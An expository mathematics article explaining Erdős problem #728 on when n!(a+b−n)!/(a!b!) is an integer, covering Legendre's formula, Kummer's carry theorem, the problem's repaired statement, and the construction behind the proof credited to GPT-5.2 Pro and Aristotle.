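# Erdős problem #728 and the proof by GPT-5.2 Pro: factorial divisibility with a logarithmic gap

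## How prime powers divide factorials and binomial coefficients

Erdős problem #728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another. In *On the Prime Factors of C(2n,n)*, Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) asked whether n!(a+b−n)!/(a!b!) can be an integer when a and b are both sizeable fractions of n and a+b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. The answer is yes, and for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many triples (a,b,n) make the quotient an integer with a+b−n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a computer-checked proof. Sothanaphan (2026) rewrote that proof as ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. Throughout, log is the natural logarithm and k is the gap a+b−n.

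The number theory behind this answer consists of two results. Adrien-Marie Legendre's 1808 formula gives the exponent of a prime in a factorial, and Ernst Kummer's 1852 theorem gives the exponent of a prime in a binomial coefficient as the number of carries in an addition.

### Divisibility one prime at a time

The factorial n! is the product 1·2·3·…·n. The binomial coefficient C(n,r) = n!/(r!(n−r)!) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n, and appears in row n of Pascal's triangle. An integer x divides an integer y when y/x is an integer.

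C(n,r) is always a whole number because it counts the ways to choose r objects from n, but the quotient n!k!/(a!b!) need not be a whole number. For n = 6 and k = 2, the quotient is 1440/720 = 2 when a = 5 and b = 3, but 1440/576 = 5/2 when a = b = 4.

Checking divisibility for large numbers doesn't require multiplying out the factorials. Every positive integer factors into primes in exactly one way, and the p-adic valuation ν_p(x) is the exponent of the prime p in the factorisation of x. For example, ν_2(12) = 2, ν_2(10) = 1 and ν_2(11) = 0. Exponents add when numbers are multiplied and subtract when they are divided, so ν_p extends to fractions, where it can be negative. A fraction is therefore an integer exactly when its ν_p is at least 0 for every prime p, a test that Pomerance (2015) uses in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. The fraction 5/2 is not an integer because ν_2(5/2)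 = −1, and the factor of 5 in the numerator cannot cancel the 2 in the denominator.

The question of 1975 therefore splits into separate inequalities, one for each prime p:

ν_p(a!) + ν_p(b!) ≤ ν_p(n!) + ν_p(k!).

A prime larger than both a and b divides neither a! nor b!, so only finitely many primes need checking for any given triple.

### Legendre's formula

To use these inequalities one needs ν_p of a factorial without computing the factorial. Legendre's formula is

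ν_p(n!) = ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + …,

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to an integer. The reason is a simple count. Among 1, 2, …, n there are ⌊n/p⌋ multiples of p, and each puts one factor of p into n!. The ⌊n/p²⌋ multiples of p² each put in one more, the multiples of p³ yet another, and so on until the power of p exceeds n and the terms become 0. For 12! and p = 2 the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. For p = 3 it is 4 + 1 = 5.

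Granville (1997), in *Elementary Number Theory and the Proof of Theorem 1*, proves the formula by a recursion that is also useful for calculation. The multiples of p up to n are p, 2p, 3p, …, and dividing each by p leaves factors whose product is ⌊n/p⌋!. For example, ν_2(12!) = 6 + ν_2(6!) = 6 + 3 + ν_2(3!) = 6 + 3 + 1 = 10.

The same quantity has a closed form in terms of digits. Let s_p(n) be the sum of the digits of n in base p. Then, as Alekseyev, Amdeberhan and colleagues (2025), in *On the p-adic valuations of values of Legendre polynomials*, state it,

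ν_p(n!) = (n − s_p(n))/(p − 1).

In base 2 the number 12 is 1100, with digit sum 2, and (12 − 2)/1 = 10. In base 3 it is 110, again with digit sum 2, and (12 − 2)/2 = 5. Both results match the sums of rounded-down quotients.

Goodman-Strauss (2024) derives the digit form in a few lines in *A remark on Pascal's Triangle*. If the base-p digits of n are numbered from the right, starting at 0, then digit j is ⌊n/p^j⌋ − p⌊n/p^(j+1)⌋, just as the tens digit of 347 is 34 − 10·3 = 4. The digit sum s_p(n) is the sum of this expression over all j. The first terms add up to n + ν_p(n!), because the j = 0 term is n and the rest are Legendre's sum. The subtracted terms add up to p·ν_p(n!). Therefore s_p(n) = n − (p − 1)ν_p(n!), which gives ν_p(n!) = (n − s_p(n))/(p − 1).

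The digit form makes the question much easier to see. The main part of ν_p(n!) is n/(p − 1), and the digit sum is a small correction to it. In the inequality for problem #728 the main parts cancel completely, because a + b = n + k by the definition of k. All that remains is a comparison of digit sums:

s_p(n) + s_p(k) ≤ s_p(a) + s_p(b) for every prime p.

For n = 6 and k = 2, the base-2 digit sums on the left side add up to 2 + 1 = 3. If a = b = 4, the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, which is one too small, so the quotient 6!·2!/(4!·4!) = 5/2 has a factor of 2 in its denominator. If a = 5 and b = 3, the right side is 2 + 2 = 4, which is one more than necessary, and the quotient is 2.

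### Kummer's theorem

The proof of problem #728 works with the central binomial coefficient C(2m,m) = (2m)!/(m!m!), the middle entry of row 2m of Pascal's triangle. Applying the digit form to the three factorials, the terms 2m, m and m cancel, and

ν_p(C(2m,m)) = (2s_p(m) − s_p(2m))/(p − 1).

The numerator is the amount by which the total of the digits falls when m is added to itself. If there are no carries, each digit of 2m is twice the corresponding digit of m, so the total stays the same. When a column adds up to p or more, p is subtracted from that column and 1 is carried to the next, which lowers the total by p − 1. Goodman-Strauss illustrates this in base 7 with 253 + 415 = 1001. The digits add up to 20 before the addition and 2 after it, a fall of 18, because each of the three carries lowers the total by 6.

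Dividing the total loss by p − 1 therefore gives the number of carries. This proves Kummer's theorem for the central binomial coefficient, which states that ν_p(C(2m,m)) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. Below, κ_p(m) denotes this number.

C(12,6) = 924 is small enough to check in full by doubling m = 6 in each prime base.

| Prime p | 6 in base p | 12 in base p | Carries | Power of p in 924 |
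|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 1100 | 2 | 2² |
| 3 | 20 | 110 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 11 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Adding 6 to itself in base 2 (110 + 110) produces two carries, one in each column except the units. In base 3 (20 + 20) only the column 2 + 2 carries. In base 5 (11 + 11) neither column carries, so 5 does not divide 924. In bases 7 and 11 the sum 12 does not fit in one digit, so there is one carry. In prime bases from 13 upwards 12 is a single digit, so no larger prime divides 924. These carries give the factorization 924 = 2²·3·7·11.

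Pomerance proves the theorem differently, directly from Legendre's sum, and his version gives a separate test for a carry at each place. A carry passes out of the last j digits of m exactly when those digits, read as a number, are at least p^j/2. This cannot happen when p^j is larger than 2m, so κ_p(m) is at most log(2m)/log p, and the full power of p in C(2m,m) never exceeds 2m. In the example, the prime powers are 4, 3, 7 and 11, all below 12.

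The same derivation works for any binomial coefficient C(i+j,i), so the exponent of p is the number of carries when i and j are added in base p. This gives a third way to state the 1975 question. Sothanaphan writes N for the common sum a + b = n + k and notes that the required divisibility is equivalent to C(N,k) dividing C(N,a). By Kummer's theorem, this means that a + b must have at least as many carries as n + k in every prime base. For example, take N = 8 with n = 6 and k = 2. In base 2, the sum 6 + 2 has two carries, 4 + 4 has one and 5 + 3 has three, so a = b = 4 again fails the condition, while a = 5, b = 3 meets it in this base.

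### Which digits carry, and how often

Suppose m is added to itself in base p, and let d be a digit of m. If d is at least p/2, then d + d is at least p, so the column carries whether or not it receives a carry from the right. If d is less than p/2, the column does not carry, except when p is odd and d = (p − 1)/2. In that case d + d = p − 1, so the column carries exactly when it receives a carry.

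In base 3 the middle digit is 1. The number 4 is 11 in base 3, so adding 4 to itself produces no carries, and C(8,4) = 70 is not divisible by 3. The number 5 is 12 in base 3. Adding 5 to itself produces a carry at the last digit, which causes a second carry at the 1 next to it, so C(10,5) = 252 is divisible by 9, although 5 has only one digit above 3/2.

So the number of base-p digits of m that are at least p/2 is a lower bound for κ_p(m). For p = 2 the bound is exact, so ν_2(C(2m,m)) is the number of 1s in the binary expansion of m. The proof of problem #728 uses only the lower bound. C(2m,m) is not divisible by p if and only if every base-p digit of m is less than p/2, a fact that Erdős and colleagues use throughout their 1975 paper.

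Among the numbers from 0 to p^L − 1, every string of L base-p digits occurs exactly once, so the digits of a number drawn uniformly at random from that range are independent and each of the p possible values is equally likely. For p = 2, half the digits are large on average. For an odd prime, (p − 1)/2 of the p possible digits are large, so the average share is (p − 1)/(2p). This is 1/3 for p = 3, 2/5 for p = 5 and 5/11 for p = 11, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows.

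The share of places that carry is closer to half than these figures suggest, because of the middle digit. Sothanaphan works this out by following the carry from one place to the next. For odd p, a place with no incoming carry produces one with probability (p − 1)/(2p). With an incoming carry the middle digit also counts, and the probability rises to (p + 1)/(2p). If c is the long-run share of places that carry, then

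c = c·(p + 1)/(2p) + (1 − c)·(p − 1)/(2p),

and the solution is c = 1/2 for every odd p. Since m has about log m/log p digits in base p, a typical m has about log m/(2 log p) carries. The power of p in C(2m,m) is then roughly the square root of m, for each small prime.

Individual numbers can differ a lot from this. For m = 1000, the binary expansion 1111101000 has six 1s, so 2⁶ divides C(2000,1000). But 1000 is 1101001 in base 3, which has no digit 2, so C(2000,1000) is not divisible by 3. The chance that seven random base-3 digits contain no 2 is (2/3)⁷, a little under 6 per cent.

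Such accidents become very rare as the number of digits grows. Pomerance (2026), in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, compares large digits with heads in a run of coin tosses. For large N, the chance that N tosses of a fair coin give at most 0.4N heads is below e^(−0.02N), a bound of about two in a billion for a thousand tosses. For odd primes, large digits are slightly less common than heads, so the estimate needs a small adjustment, but the exponential decay is the same.

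### Density 1

Asymptotic density gives a precise meaning to statements about "typical" integers. For a set S of positive integers, let S(x) be the number of its members up to x. The asymptotic density of S is the limit of S(x)/x as x grows, if the limit exists. The odd numbers have density 1/2 and the primes have density 0. The numbers with an even number of decimal digits, an example in Pomerance's 2015 paper, have no density because their share of the integers up to x keeps oscillating between about 1/11 and about 10/11.

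A set of integers has density 1, or contains almost all integers, if its share of the integers up to x tends to 1 as x grows. For example, C(2m,m) is divisible by 3 for almost all m. The exceptions are the m whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, so each digit has two possible values instead of three. Pomerance deduces that there are at most 3x^0.631 exceptions up to x, which is less than 2 per cent of the integers up to a million and about 0.01 per cent of those up to 10¹². Erdős and colleagues had already proved the sharper result that, for any fixed prime p and any ε > 0, the largest power of p dividing C(2m,m) lies between m^(1/2−ε) and m^(1/2+ε) for almost all m.

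A property that holds with density 1 can still have infinitely many exceptions. In the example just given, every power of 3 is an exception, since its base-3 digits are a single 1 followed by zeros. It can also be very hard to determine whether there are infinitely many exceptions. For m = 1, 10 and 756, C(2m,m) has no prime factor in common with 105 = 3·5·7, and Graham offered $1,000 for settling whether there are infinitely many such m (Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt, 2023, *On a conjecture of Graham on the p-divisibility of central binomial coefficients*).

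Any finite number of density-1 conditions can be imposed together, because a finite union of sets of density 0 has density 0. In Problem #728, however, the gap k grows with n, and so does the list of small primes at which m needs enough carries. One therefore needs a bound on the number of exceptions at each prime, not just density 0, and the sum of these bounds over the whole list must be small.

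## What the 1975 question asked

Erdős and colleagues put the question on the last page of their text, among "a few random remarks" about the divisibility of binomial coefficients. Several of these remarks concern how much the two factorials in the denominator of (2m)!/(m!m!) can grow while the quotient remains an integer. Replacing one m by m+1 always leaves an integer, because m+1 divides C(2m,m). Balakran proved in 1929 that replacing both leaves an integer for infinitely many m. For example, m = 5 gives 10!/(6!6!) = 7. With n = 2m, the gap can be any fixed number for infinitely many m, and even a small constant times log m. Erdős and colleagues thought it certain that (2m)!/((m+j)!(m+j)!) is an integer infinitely often for every fixed j, but they could not prove this even for j = 2.

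They then recalled an older theorem of Erdős that if n!/(a!b!) is an integer, then a+b is less than n + c log n for some absolute constant c. They first asked whether the small primes alone impose this limit, and then added the question that became problem #728: if a and b are both greater than εn, and a+b is greater than n + c log n, "can it happen" that n!(a+b−n)!/(a!b!) is an integer?

They wrote nothing more about it, leaving open whether c is small or large, whether it is fixed in advance, and whether a single triple (a,b,n) would be enough. The size of c determines whether the question was already answered in 1975. They also set a lower limit on a and b but no upper limit, which allows solutions that take one line to check.

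### Erdős's bound of 1968

Erdős published his bound as Aufgabe 557 ("problem 557") in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*. The prime 2 is enough to prove it. For p = 2 the digit form of Legendre's formula is ν_2(x!) = x − s_2(x), where s_2(x) is the number of 1s in the binary expansion of x. If a!b! divides n!, then ν_2(a!) + ν_2(b!) is at most ν_2(n!), so

a − s_2(a) + b − s_2(b) ≤ n − s_2(n).

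Moving the digit sums to the right gives

k = a + b − n ≤ s_2(a) + s_2(b) − s_2(n).

Since a! and b! divide n!, both a and b are at most n. A number with s ones in binary is at least 2^s − 1, so s_2(a) and s_2(b) are each at most log_2(n+1). Since s_2(n) is at least 1, the right-hand side, and therefore k, is at most 2 log_2(n+1) − 1. This is less than 2 log_2 n for every n ≥ 3. In natural logarithms the bound is (2/log 2) log n, or about 2.89 log n.

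For example, the identity 6!·7! = 10! has gap k = 6 + 7 − 10 = 3. In binary, 6, 7 and 10 are 110, 111 and 1010, so the digit sums give 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, exactly the gap. The cruder bound 2 log_2 10 is about 6.6.

Erdős also observed that the bound is sharp up to the constant, since gaps of some positive constant times log n occur for infinitely many n. Erdős and Graham wrote that the best possible constant is unknown, according to *Problem #400* on the Erdős Problems website, Thomas Bloom's online collection of questions that Erdős posed.

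The 1968 argument does not limit k once the numerator includes k!. The condition at the prime 2 becomes s_2(n) + s_2(k) ≤ s_2(a) + s_2(b), where s_2 is the sum of the binary digits. This restricts the number of 1s in the binary expansion of k, but a very large k can have just a single 1. The conditions at the other primes also involve only digit sums. So the argument gives no reason to expect the answer "no" to the 1975 question, however large c is.

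### A small constant

Directly after the 1968 bound, Erdős and colleagues remark that if k is c log m rounded down, then (2m)!/(m!(m+k)!) is an integer for all m outside a set of density 0. They omit the proof as "fairly simple" and don't mention here that c has to be small. Sothanaphan shows that the remark holds for any c below 1/(2 log 2), about 0.72, and that for larger c the ratio is a non-integer for almost all m.

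Cancelling m! turns the remark into a statement about consecutive integers:

(2m)!/(m!(m+k)!) = C(2m,m)/((m+1)(m+2)…(m+k)).

For m = 5 and k = 2 this is 252/(6·7) = 6, but for m = 6 and k = 2 it is 924/(7·8) = 33/2, so the result is an integer in some small cases and not in others. In this form the remark is the same as a theorem that Sothanaphan reports had already appeared in the published solutions to Aufgabe 557.

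The remark answers the 1975 question when c is small. Erdős and colleagues do not draw this consequence, but it is a short inference from their text. Let n = 2m, a = m+k and b = m. Then a+b = n+k, and both a and b are at least n/2, so they exceed εn for any ε below 1/2. A slightly larger constant in the remark makes up for the difference between log m and log 2m. So a!b! divides n! for almost all m. It therefore also divides n!k!, which makes the quotient in the question an integer, though the factor k! is not needed.

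The factor k! does contribute in the example that failed. With m = 6 and k = 2, the triple is n = 12, a = 8 and b = 6. The quotient 12!/(8!6!) is 33/2, and multiplying by k! = 2 cancels the denominator, leaving 33.

When k is above 2.89 log n, Erdős's bound implies that n!/(a!b!) is never an integer, so k! must always cancel what remains of the denominator. For example, take n = 2¹⁰⁰ and k = 693, which is about 10 log n, and let a and b be smaller than n. Each of a and b has at most 100 binary digits, so a!b! contains at least 693 − (100 + 100 − 1) = 494 more factors of 2 than n! does. In binary, 693 is 1010110101, which has six 1s, so 693! supplies 693 − 6 = 687 factors of 2. That is enough if a and b have at least seven 1s between them, as nearly every choice does. The prime 2 is therefore easy to handle on its own, but it is difficult to find a and b that work for all primes at once.

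### Trivial solutions

For a large constant, the question as worded also has an easy answer, though surely not the intended one. If a = b = n, then k = n, the quotient is n!n!/(n!n!) = 1, and n is greater than c log n for any fixed c once n is large enough. More generally, if a = n, then b = k and the quotient is still 1 for every b.

Requiring a and b to be smaller than n does not help much. Let b = n−1 and let a be a divisor of n. The gap is a−1, and

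n!(a−1)!/(a!(n−1)!) = n/a,

which is an integer by the choice of a. For n = 10 and a = 5 this is 10!·4!/(5!·9!) = 2. Taking a = n/2 for every even n gives infinitely many solutions in which both numbers are at least n/2 and the gap is n/2 − 1, far more than any multiple of log n.

If a and b may be larger than n, the gap need not even be limited in terms of n. Choose any n and any whole number w ≥ 0, and let

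a = n+w+1 and b = (n+w+1)!/n! − 1.

The gap is then k = b+w+1. Dividing k! by b! leaves (b+1)(b+2)…(b+w+1), and dividing a! by n! leaves (n+w+1)!/n!, which is b+1 by the choice of b. The factor b+1 cancels, so n!k!/(a!b!) is (b+2)…(b+w+1), or 1 if w = 0. With n = 3 and w = 1, a = 5, b = 19 and k = 21, and 3!·21!/(5!·19!) = 21. Keeping n at 3 and increasing w makes the gap arbitrarily large.

The binomial form of the question connects these solutions. It requires C(N,k) to divide C(N,a), where N = a+b = n+k. Both are entries in row N of Pascal's triangle, and the quotient in the question is their ratio C(N,a)/C(N,k). If a = b = n, then k = a, and the condition is that C(2n,n) divides itself. If b = n−1, then a = k+1, so the two entries are neighbours and their ratio simplifies to n/a. In the solutions with w, C(N,a) is w+1 places beyond C(N,n), which equals C(N,k) by the symmetry of the row.

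Forbidding only the cases listed so far would leave others of the same sort. For example, when b = n−2, the gap is a−2 and the quotient is n(n−1)/(a(a−1)). This equals 2 for n = 21 and a = 15, since 21·20 = 420 and 15·14 = 210, and also for n = 120 and a = 85. There are infinitely many such pairs, because completing the squares turns n(n−1) = 2a(a−1) into a Pell equation, a classical type with infinitely many solutions. In all of them a is about 0.71n, so the lower limit εn does not exclude them if ε is small.

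### The repaired statement

One of the two natural ways to remove the trivial solutions is to cap a and b at (1−ε)n. In Pascal's triangle this keeps position n at least εn places from both a and b, so the two entries cannot coincide or be only a few places apart when n is large. The cap also makes the original lower limit redundant, because a = n + k − b ≥ εn + k, and likewise for b.

The other is to keep the gap logarithmic, between C₁ log n and C₂ log n for constants C₁ < C₂. If a = n, then b = k is at most C₂ log n, which is below εn for large n, so the original lower limit on b excludes this case. If b = n−1, then a = k+1 is too small for the same reason. In general, the lower limit on b gives a = n + k − b < (1−ε)n + C₂ log n, so a logarithmic gap implies the cap, with a slightly smaller ε, for all large n.

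Sothanaphan's theorem includes both conditions. The gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and a and b lie between εn and (1−ε)n, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* is a formal version with the logarithmic window but without the cap. It belongs to a collection of conjectures written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For all sufficiently small ε, every C > 0 and every C′ > C, it requires one triple with a and b above εn and a gap k between C log n and C′ log n. This implies infinitely many triples, because the interval from C to C′ contains infinitely many smaller intervals that do not overlap, and applying the statement to each gives a triple with a different value of k/log n.

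| Version | Limits on a and b | Gap k | Number of triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős and colleagues | above εn | above c log n, with c unspecified | unspecified |
| Google DeepMind | above εn | between C log n and C′ log n, for every 0 < C < C′ | one for each choice of constants, hence infinitely many |
| Sothanaphan | between εn and (1−ε)n | between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for every 0 < C₁ < C₂ | infinitely many |

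After Kevin Barreto, who operated the AI systems, announced a first proof on January 4, 2026, participants in the Erdős Problems forum pointed out that the problem was vague and settled on the version they took to be intended. Sothanaphan does not attribute the decision to any one person, and thanks a group that includes Bloom, Barreto, Boris Alexeev and the mathematician Terence Tao. Sothanaphan describes the cap as only "one way" to exclude the easy families. Google DeepMind noted beside its formal statement that the version then on the website was trivial because nothing kept a+b within a constant multiple of log n from n. The window answers that objection.

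Tao described the original problem as misformulated and said the website's community had reconstructed its intended spirit only in the preceding months. That is a fair description, since the 1975 text includes neither the cap nor an upper limit on the gap. The upper limit is in one respect stricter than the original wording, which required only a gap above c log n. Once the cap is in place, a gap of √n would also satisfy that wording.

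Still, the 1975 condition that a and b exceed εn is a clue in favour of the repair. For gaps of size c log n, it rules out a = n with b = k, and a = n−1 with b = k+1, which would otherwise solve the problem at once. For gaps comparable to n, it no longer rules out either. Most likely, Erdős and his colleagues had logarithmic gaps in mind, chose a condition that works for gaps of that size, and did not notice that "greater than" also allows much larger ones. This is a guess about what they were thinking.

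### Small c or every c

The repair alone does not settle how large c was meant to be. The remarks just before the question suggest a small constant, since they use the letter c for small constants, once explicitly for a "sufficiently small absolute constant". The initial wording on the Erdős Problems website was also ambiguous, because "sufficiently small" could describe both C > 0 and ε > 0 or only ε.

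Under the small-constant reading, Erdős and colleagues asked a question they had answered one paragraph earlier. There they wrote that n!/(a!b!) is an integer for almost all m, with n = 2m and a gap of c log m, and that the proof was not hard. It is difficult to see why they would then multiply by (a+b−n)! and ask whether the result can ever be an integer.

The paragraph that contains the question supports the opposite reading. It opens by recalling that n!/(a!b!) cannot be an integer when a+b > n + c log n, where c has to be large enough for Erdős's bound to apply. The companion question then begins "To every c". The next question uses the same inequality. The natural reading is that a and b are now beyond the 1968 limit and the extra factor (a+b−n)! may or may not make up the difference, which gives that factor a purpose.

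In 1980 Erdős and Graham asked a related question in which the gap exceeds f(r) log n, where f(r) tends to infinity as one ignores more of the small primes. *Problem #401* notes that the quantifiers are ambiguous there too, so the later question is only weak evidence of what the 1975 question meant. But it does show that at least two of the four authors were interested in arbitrarily large multiples of log n.

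The forum's participants also adopted the large-constant reading when they judged the first January proof to be only a partial result. This reading seems right, mainly because of the remark by Erdős and colleagues about almost all m. A narrower form of it would require only some c beyond the 1968 limit. A theorem for every c covers that form and the small constants, but not the much stronger requirement that suitable a and b exist for every large n. Erdős and colleagues raise that possibility, in a parenthesis, for the companion question but not for this one.

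## The key construction and why large primes cause no trouble

The proof for every constant uses the same triple that answers the question for a small constant:

n = 2m, a = m + k, b = m.

The factor k! now matters. When n is large compared with k, both a and b are close to n/2. This excludes the trivial solutions, so we only need to arrange the divisibility.

### Two binomial coefficients and one unknown

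With these values the quotient in the question is (2m)!k!/((m+k)!m!). It is also a ratio of two binomial coefficients, because

C(2m,m)/C(m+k,k) = (2m)!/(m!m!) · m!k!/(m+k)! = (2m)!k!/((m+k)!m!).

So a!b! divides n!k! exactly when C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m). Sothanaphan uses this equivalence as the first step of the proof. For m = 6, C(2m,m) is C(12,6) = 924, and the first six gaps give the following results.

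| Gap k | a | C(6+k,k) | 924 divided by C(6+k,k) | The same quotient without k! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 132 | 132 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 33 | 33/2 |
| 3 | 9 | 84 | 11 | 11/6 |
| 4 | 10 | 210 | 22/5 | 11/60 |
| 5 | 11 | 462 | 2 | 1/60 |
| 6 | 12 | 924 | 1 | 1/720 |

For k = 3, 9!·6! divides 12!·3! with quotient 11, although 9!·6! does not divide 12!. For k = 4, divisibility fails because 210 is a multiple of 5 and 924 is not. Divisibility holds again for k = 5 because the 5 in 5! cancels the 5 in 10. The last two rows are trivial solutions, with a = n−1 and a = n. They appear only because m is so small that a gap of 5 or 6 is comparable to n.

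A similar identity holds for any b below n. Let d = n − b. Then a = d + k, and the question becomes whether C(d+k,k) divides C(b+d,b). By Kummer's theorem, the power of p in C(b+d,b) is the number of carries when b and d are added in base p, so in general one has to control the digits of both numbers together. Taking b = d = m leaves only the digits of m to control, and the power of p in C(2m,m) is then the carry count κ_p(m).

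Equal halves have another advantage. If d + 1 is divisible by 7, the last base-7 digit of d is 6, so adding d to itself produces a carry, but adding d to some other number may not. For k = 1 and d = 6, choosing b = 6 requires 7 to divide C(12,6) = 924, which it does. Choosing b = 7 instead requires 7 to divide C(13,7) = 1716, which it does not, because the base-7 sum 6 + 10 = 16 has no carry. The argument for large primes below depends on the carry that equal halves produce.

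### The interval lemma

The other binomial coefficient, C(m+k,k), is the product (m+1)(m+2)…(m+k) divided by k!, so the power of p in it depends on how often p divides the k consecutive integers m+1, …, m+k. Let V_p(m,k) be the largest exponent j for which p^j divides at least one of these integers. For m = 6 and k = 3, they are 7, 8 and 9, so V_2 = 3 because of the 8, V_3 = 2 because of the 9, and V_7 = 1 because of the 7.

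The interval lemma states that, for every prime p and all positive integers m and k,

ν_p((m+1)(m+2)…(m+k)) ≤ ν_p(k!) + V_p(m,k).

To prove it, let N_j be the number of multiples of p^j in the block. A member divisible by p³ but not by p⁴ counts once in each of N₁, N₂ and N₃, which matches its three factors of p. The left-hand side is therefore N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + …, and the terms with j above V_p(m,k) are all 0.

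Multiples of p^j are p^j apart. If the block contains N_j of them, with N_j at least 1, then the distance from the first to the last is (N_j − 1)p^j. This distance is at most k − 1, since the whole block is no longer than that. Hence

N_j ≤ ⌊k/p^j⌋ + 1.

We add these inequalities for j = 1, 2, …, V_p(m,k). By Legendre's formula, the terms ⌊k/p^j⌋ add up to at most ν_p(k!), and the 1s add up to V_p(m,k), which proves the lemma.

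Pomerance proves the same inequality by setting aside one member of the block with the most factors of p and showing that the remaining members together have no more factors of p than k! has. For example, if p = 3 and the block is 7, 8, 9, setting aside 9 leaves 7 and 8, which have no factors of 3, while 3! has one.

Subtracting ν_p(k!) from both sides of the lemma gives

ν_p(C(m+k,k)) ≤ V_p(m,k).

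It is therefore enough to find an m for which

V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) for every prime p.

No member of the block may have more factors of p than there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. At each prime p, we therefore need to check only the member with the most factors of p, not the product of all k consecutive numbers.

### Sufficient but not necessary

The condition can fail even when the divisibility holds. With m = 6 and k = 3, the 8 in the block gives V_2 = 3, but adding 6 to itself in base 2 produces only two carries. The condition also fails at the prime 3, where V_3 = 2 and κ_3 = 1. Yet C(9,3) = 84 = 2²·3·7 divides C(12,6) = 924 = 2²·3·7·11.

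Kummer's theorem explains the difference. The exponent of 2 in C(9,3) = 84 is the number of carries when 6 and 3 are added in base 2, as 110 + 11. The units column does not carry and the next two columns do, so 84 has only two factors of 2, while V_2 includes the units column too.

The same holds in general. If adding k to m in base p produces a carry out of the last j digits, then one of the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k is a multiple of p^j, so j is at most V_p(m,k). All the carries therefore come from the last V_p(m,k) columns, which gives another proof that ν_p(C(m+k,k)) is at most V_p(m,k). The two differ by the number of those columns that do not carry.

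A column can fail to carry in this way only if p^j is at most k. If p^j is larger than k and the block contains a multiple of p^j, then adding k to the number formed by the last j digits of m gives at least p^j, so the column carries. The bound therefore exceeds the true exponent by at most ⌊log k/log p⌋, the number of powers p, p², p³, … that are at most k. For k = 3 this is 1 at both p = 2 and p = 3, which matches the excess in the example. For primes larger than k it is 0, so the bound is exact.

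Such a loss decides the outcome when m = 6 because there are so few carries. It has little effect when m is large and k is a multiple of log m, because the loss at the prime 2 is then of order log log m, while a typical m has about (log_2 m)/2 carries.

### What k! cancels

Among k consecutive integers, about k/p are multiples of p, about k/p² are multiples of p², and so on, so their product contains about k/(p−1) factors of p. The factorial k! contains about the same number, so dividing the product by k! cancels this main term and, by the interval lemma, leaves at most V_p(m,k) factors of p.

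Without this cancellation the construction would fail at the prime 2. Since C(m+k,k) is an integer, k! divides (m+1)…(m+k), so the block has at least ν_2(k!) = k − s_2(k) factors of 2, where s_2 is again the number of 1s in binary. By contrast, C(2m,m) has only s_2(m) factors of 2. If the block is to divide C(2m,m), then

k − s_2(k) ≤ s_2(m) ≤ log_2(m+1).

For any constant c greater than 1/log 2, which is about 1.44, this rules out every k above c log m once m is large enough. For almost all m the limit is half as high, because about half the binary digits of m are 1s. Sothanaphan uses this to prove that, for almost all m, the limit of about 0.72 log m for the product without k! cannot be raised.

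To see the effect of k!, take m near 10¹⁰⁰ and c = 10, so log m is about 230 and k = 2302. The second column below gives the exponent of p in k!, which is also the least number of factors of p that the block can have. The third gives the approximate number of carries for a typical m, which is half the number of base-p digits of m. The last gives the largest j for which p^j is at most k.

| Prime p | Factors of p in 2302! | Typical carries when m is doubled | Largest j with p^j ≤ 2302 |
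|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2294 | 166 | 11 |
| 3 | 1148 | 105 | 7 |
| 5 | 573 | 72 | 4 |
| 7 | 380 | 59 | 3 |
| 101 | 22 | 25 | 1 |

Without k!, doubling m would have to produce at least 2294 carries in base 2, but m has only about 333 binary digits. With k!, V_2(m,k) carries are enough. This number is at least 11, since any block of 2302 consecutive integers includes a multiple of 2¹¹ = 2048. For about 86 per cent of m, the block contains no multiple of 2¹⁴ = 16384, so V_2 is 11, 12 or 13. Doubling a typical m produces more than ten times that many carries.

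The other rows follow the same pattern, though dividing by k! becomes less necessary as p grows. At p = 101, the block has about as many factors of p as a typical m has carries, even before this division.

Digit sums show exactly how much the factor k! weakens the requirement. With k!, s_p(a) + s_p(b) − s_p(n) must be at least s_p(k) for every prime p. Without it, the same quantity must be at least k, by a lemma in *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* (2026). For example, 2302 is 100011111110 in base 2, so when k = 2302 the requirement at the prime 2 falls from 2302 to 8. This criterion is exact, unlike the condition V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m), but it involves the digits of m, m + k and 2m together. The inequality with V_p is easier to use because it separates the carries of m from the divisibility of its neighbours.

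### Primes larger than 2k

For primes above 2k, the inequality V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) holds for every m, so these primes place no restriction on the choice of m.

Let p be a prime larger than 2k and let J = V_p(m,k). If J = 0, there is nothing to prove, since the number of carries cannot be negative. Otherwise some member m + i of the block, with i between 1 and k, is a multiple of p^J. The last J digits of m + i in base p are 0, so the last J digits of m are those of p^J − i. The last digit is p − i, and the J − 1 digits before it are all p − 1, just as 1000 − 3 = 997 in decimal.

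Since i ≤ k < p/2, the digits p − i and p − 1 are both greater than p/2. Each of the last J digits of m therefore produces a carry when m is doubled, so κ_p(m) is at least J, as required.

For example, let p = 11, k = 5 and m = 118. The block runs from 119 to 123 and contains 121 = 11², so J = 2 and i = 3. In base 11, the number 118 has the digits 10 and 8, which are p − 1 and p − 3. Both are above 5.5, so doubling 118 produces two carries, and 11² divides C(236,118). The carries needed to match the factor 11² in the block occur because 118 is just below a multiple of 121.

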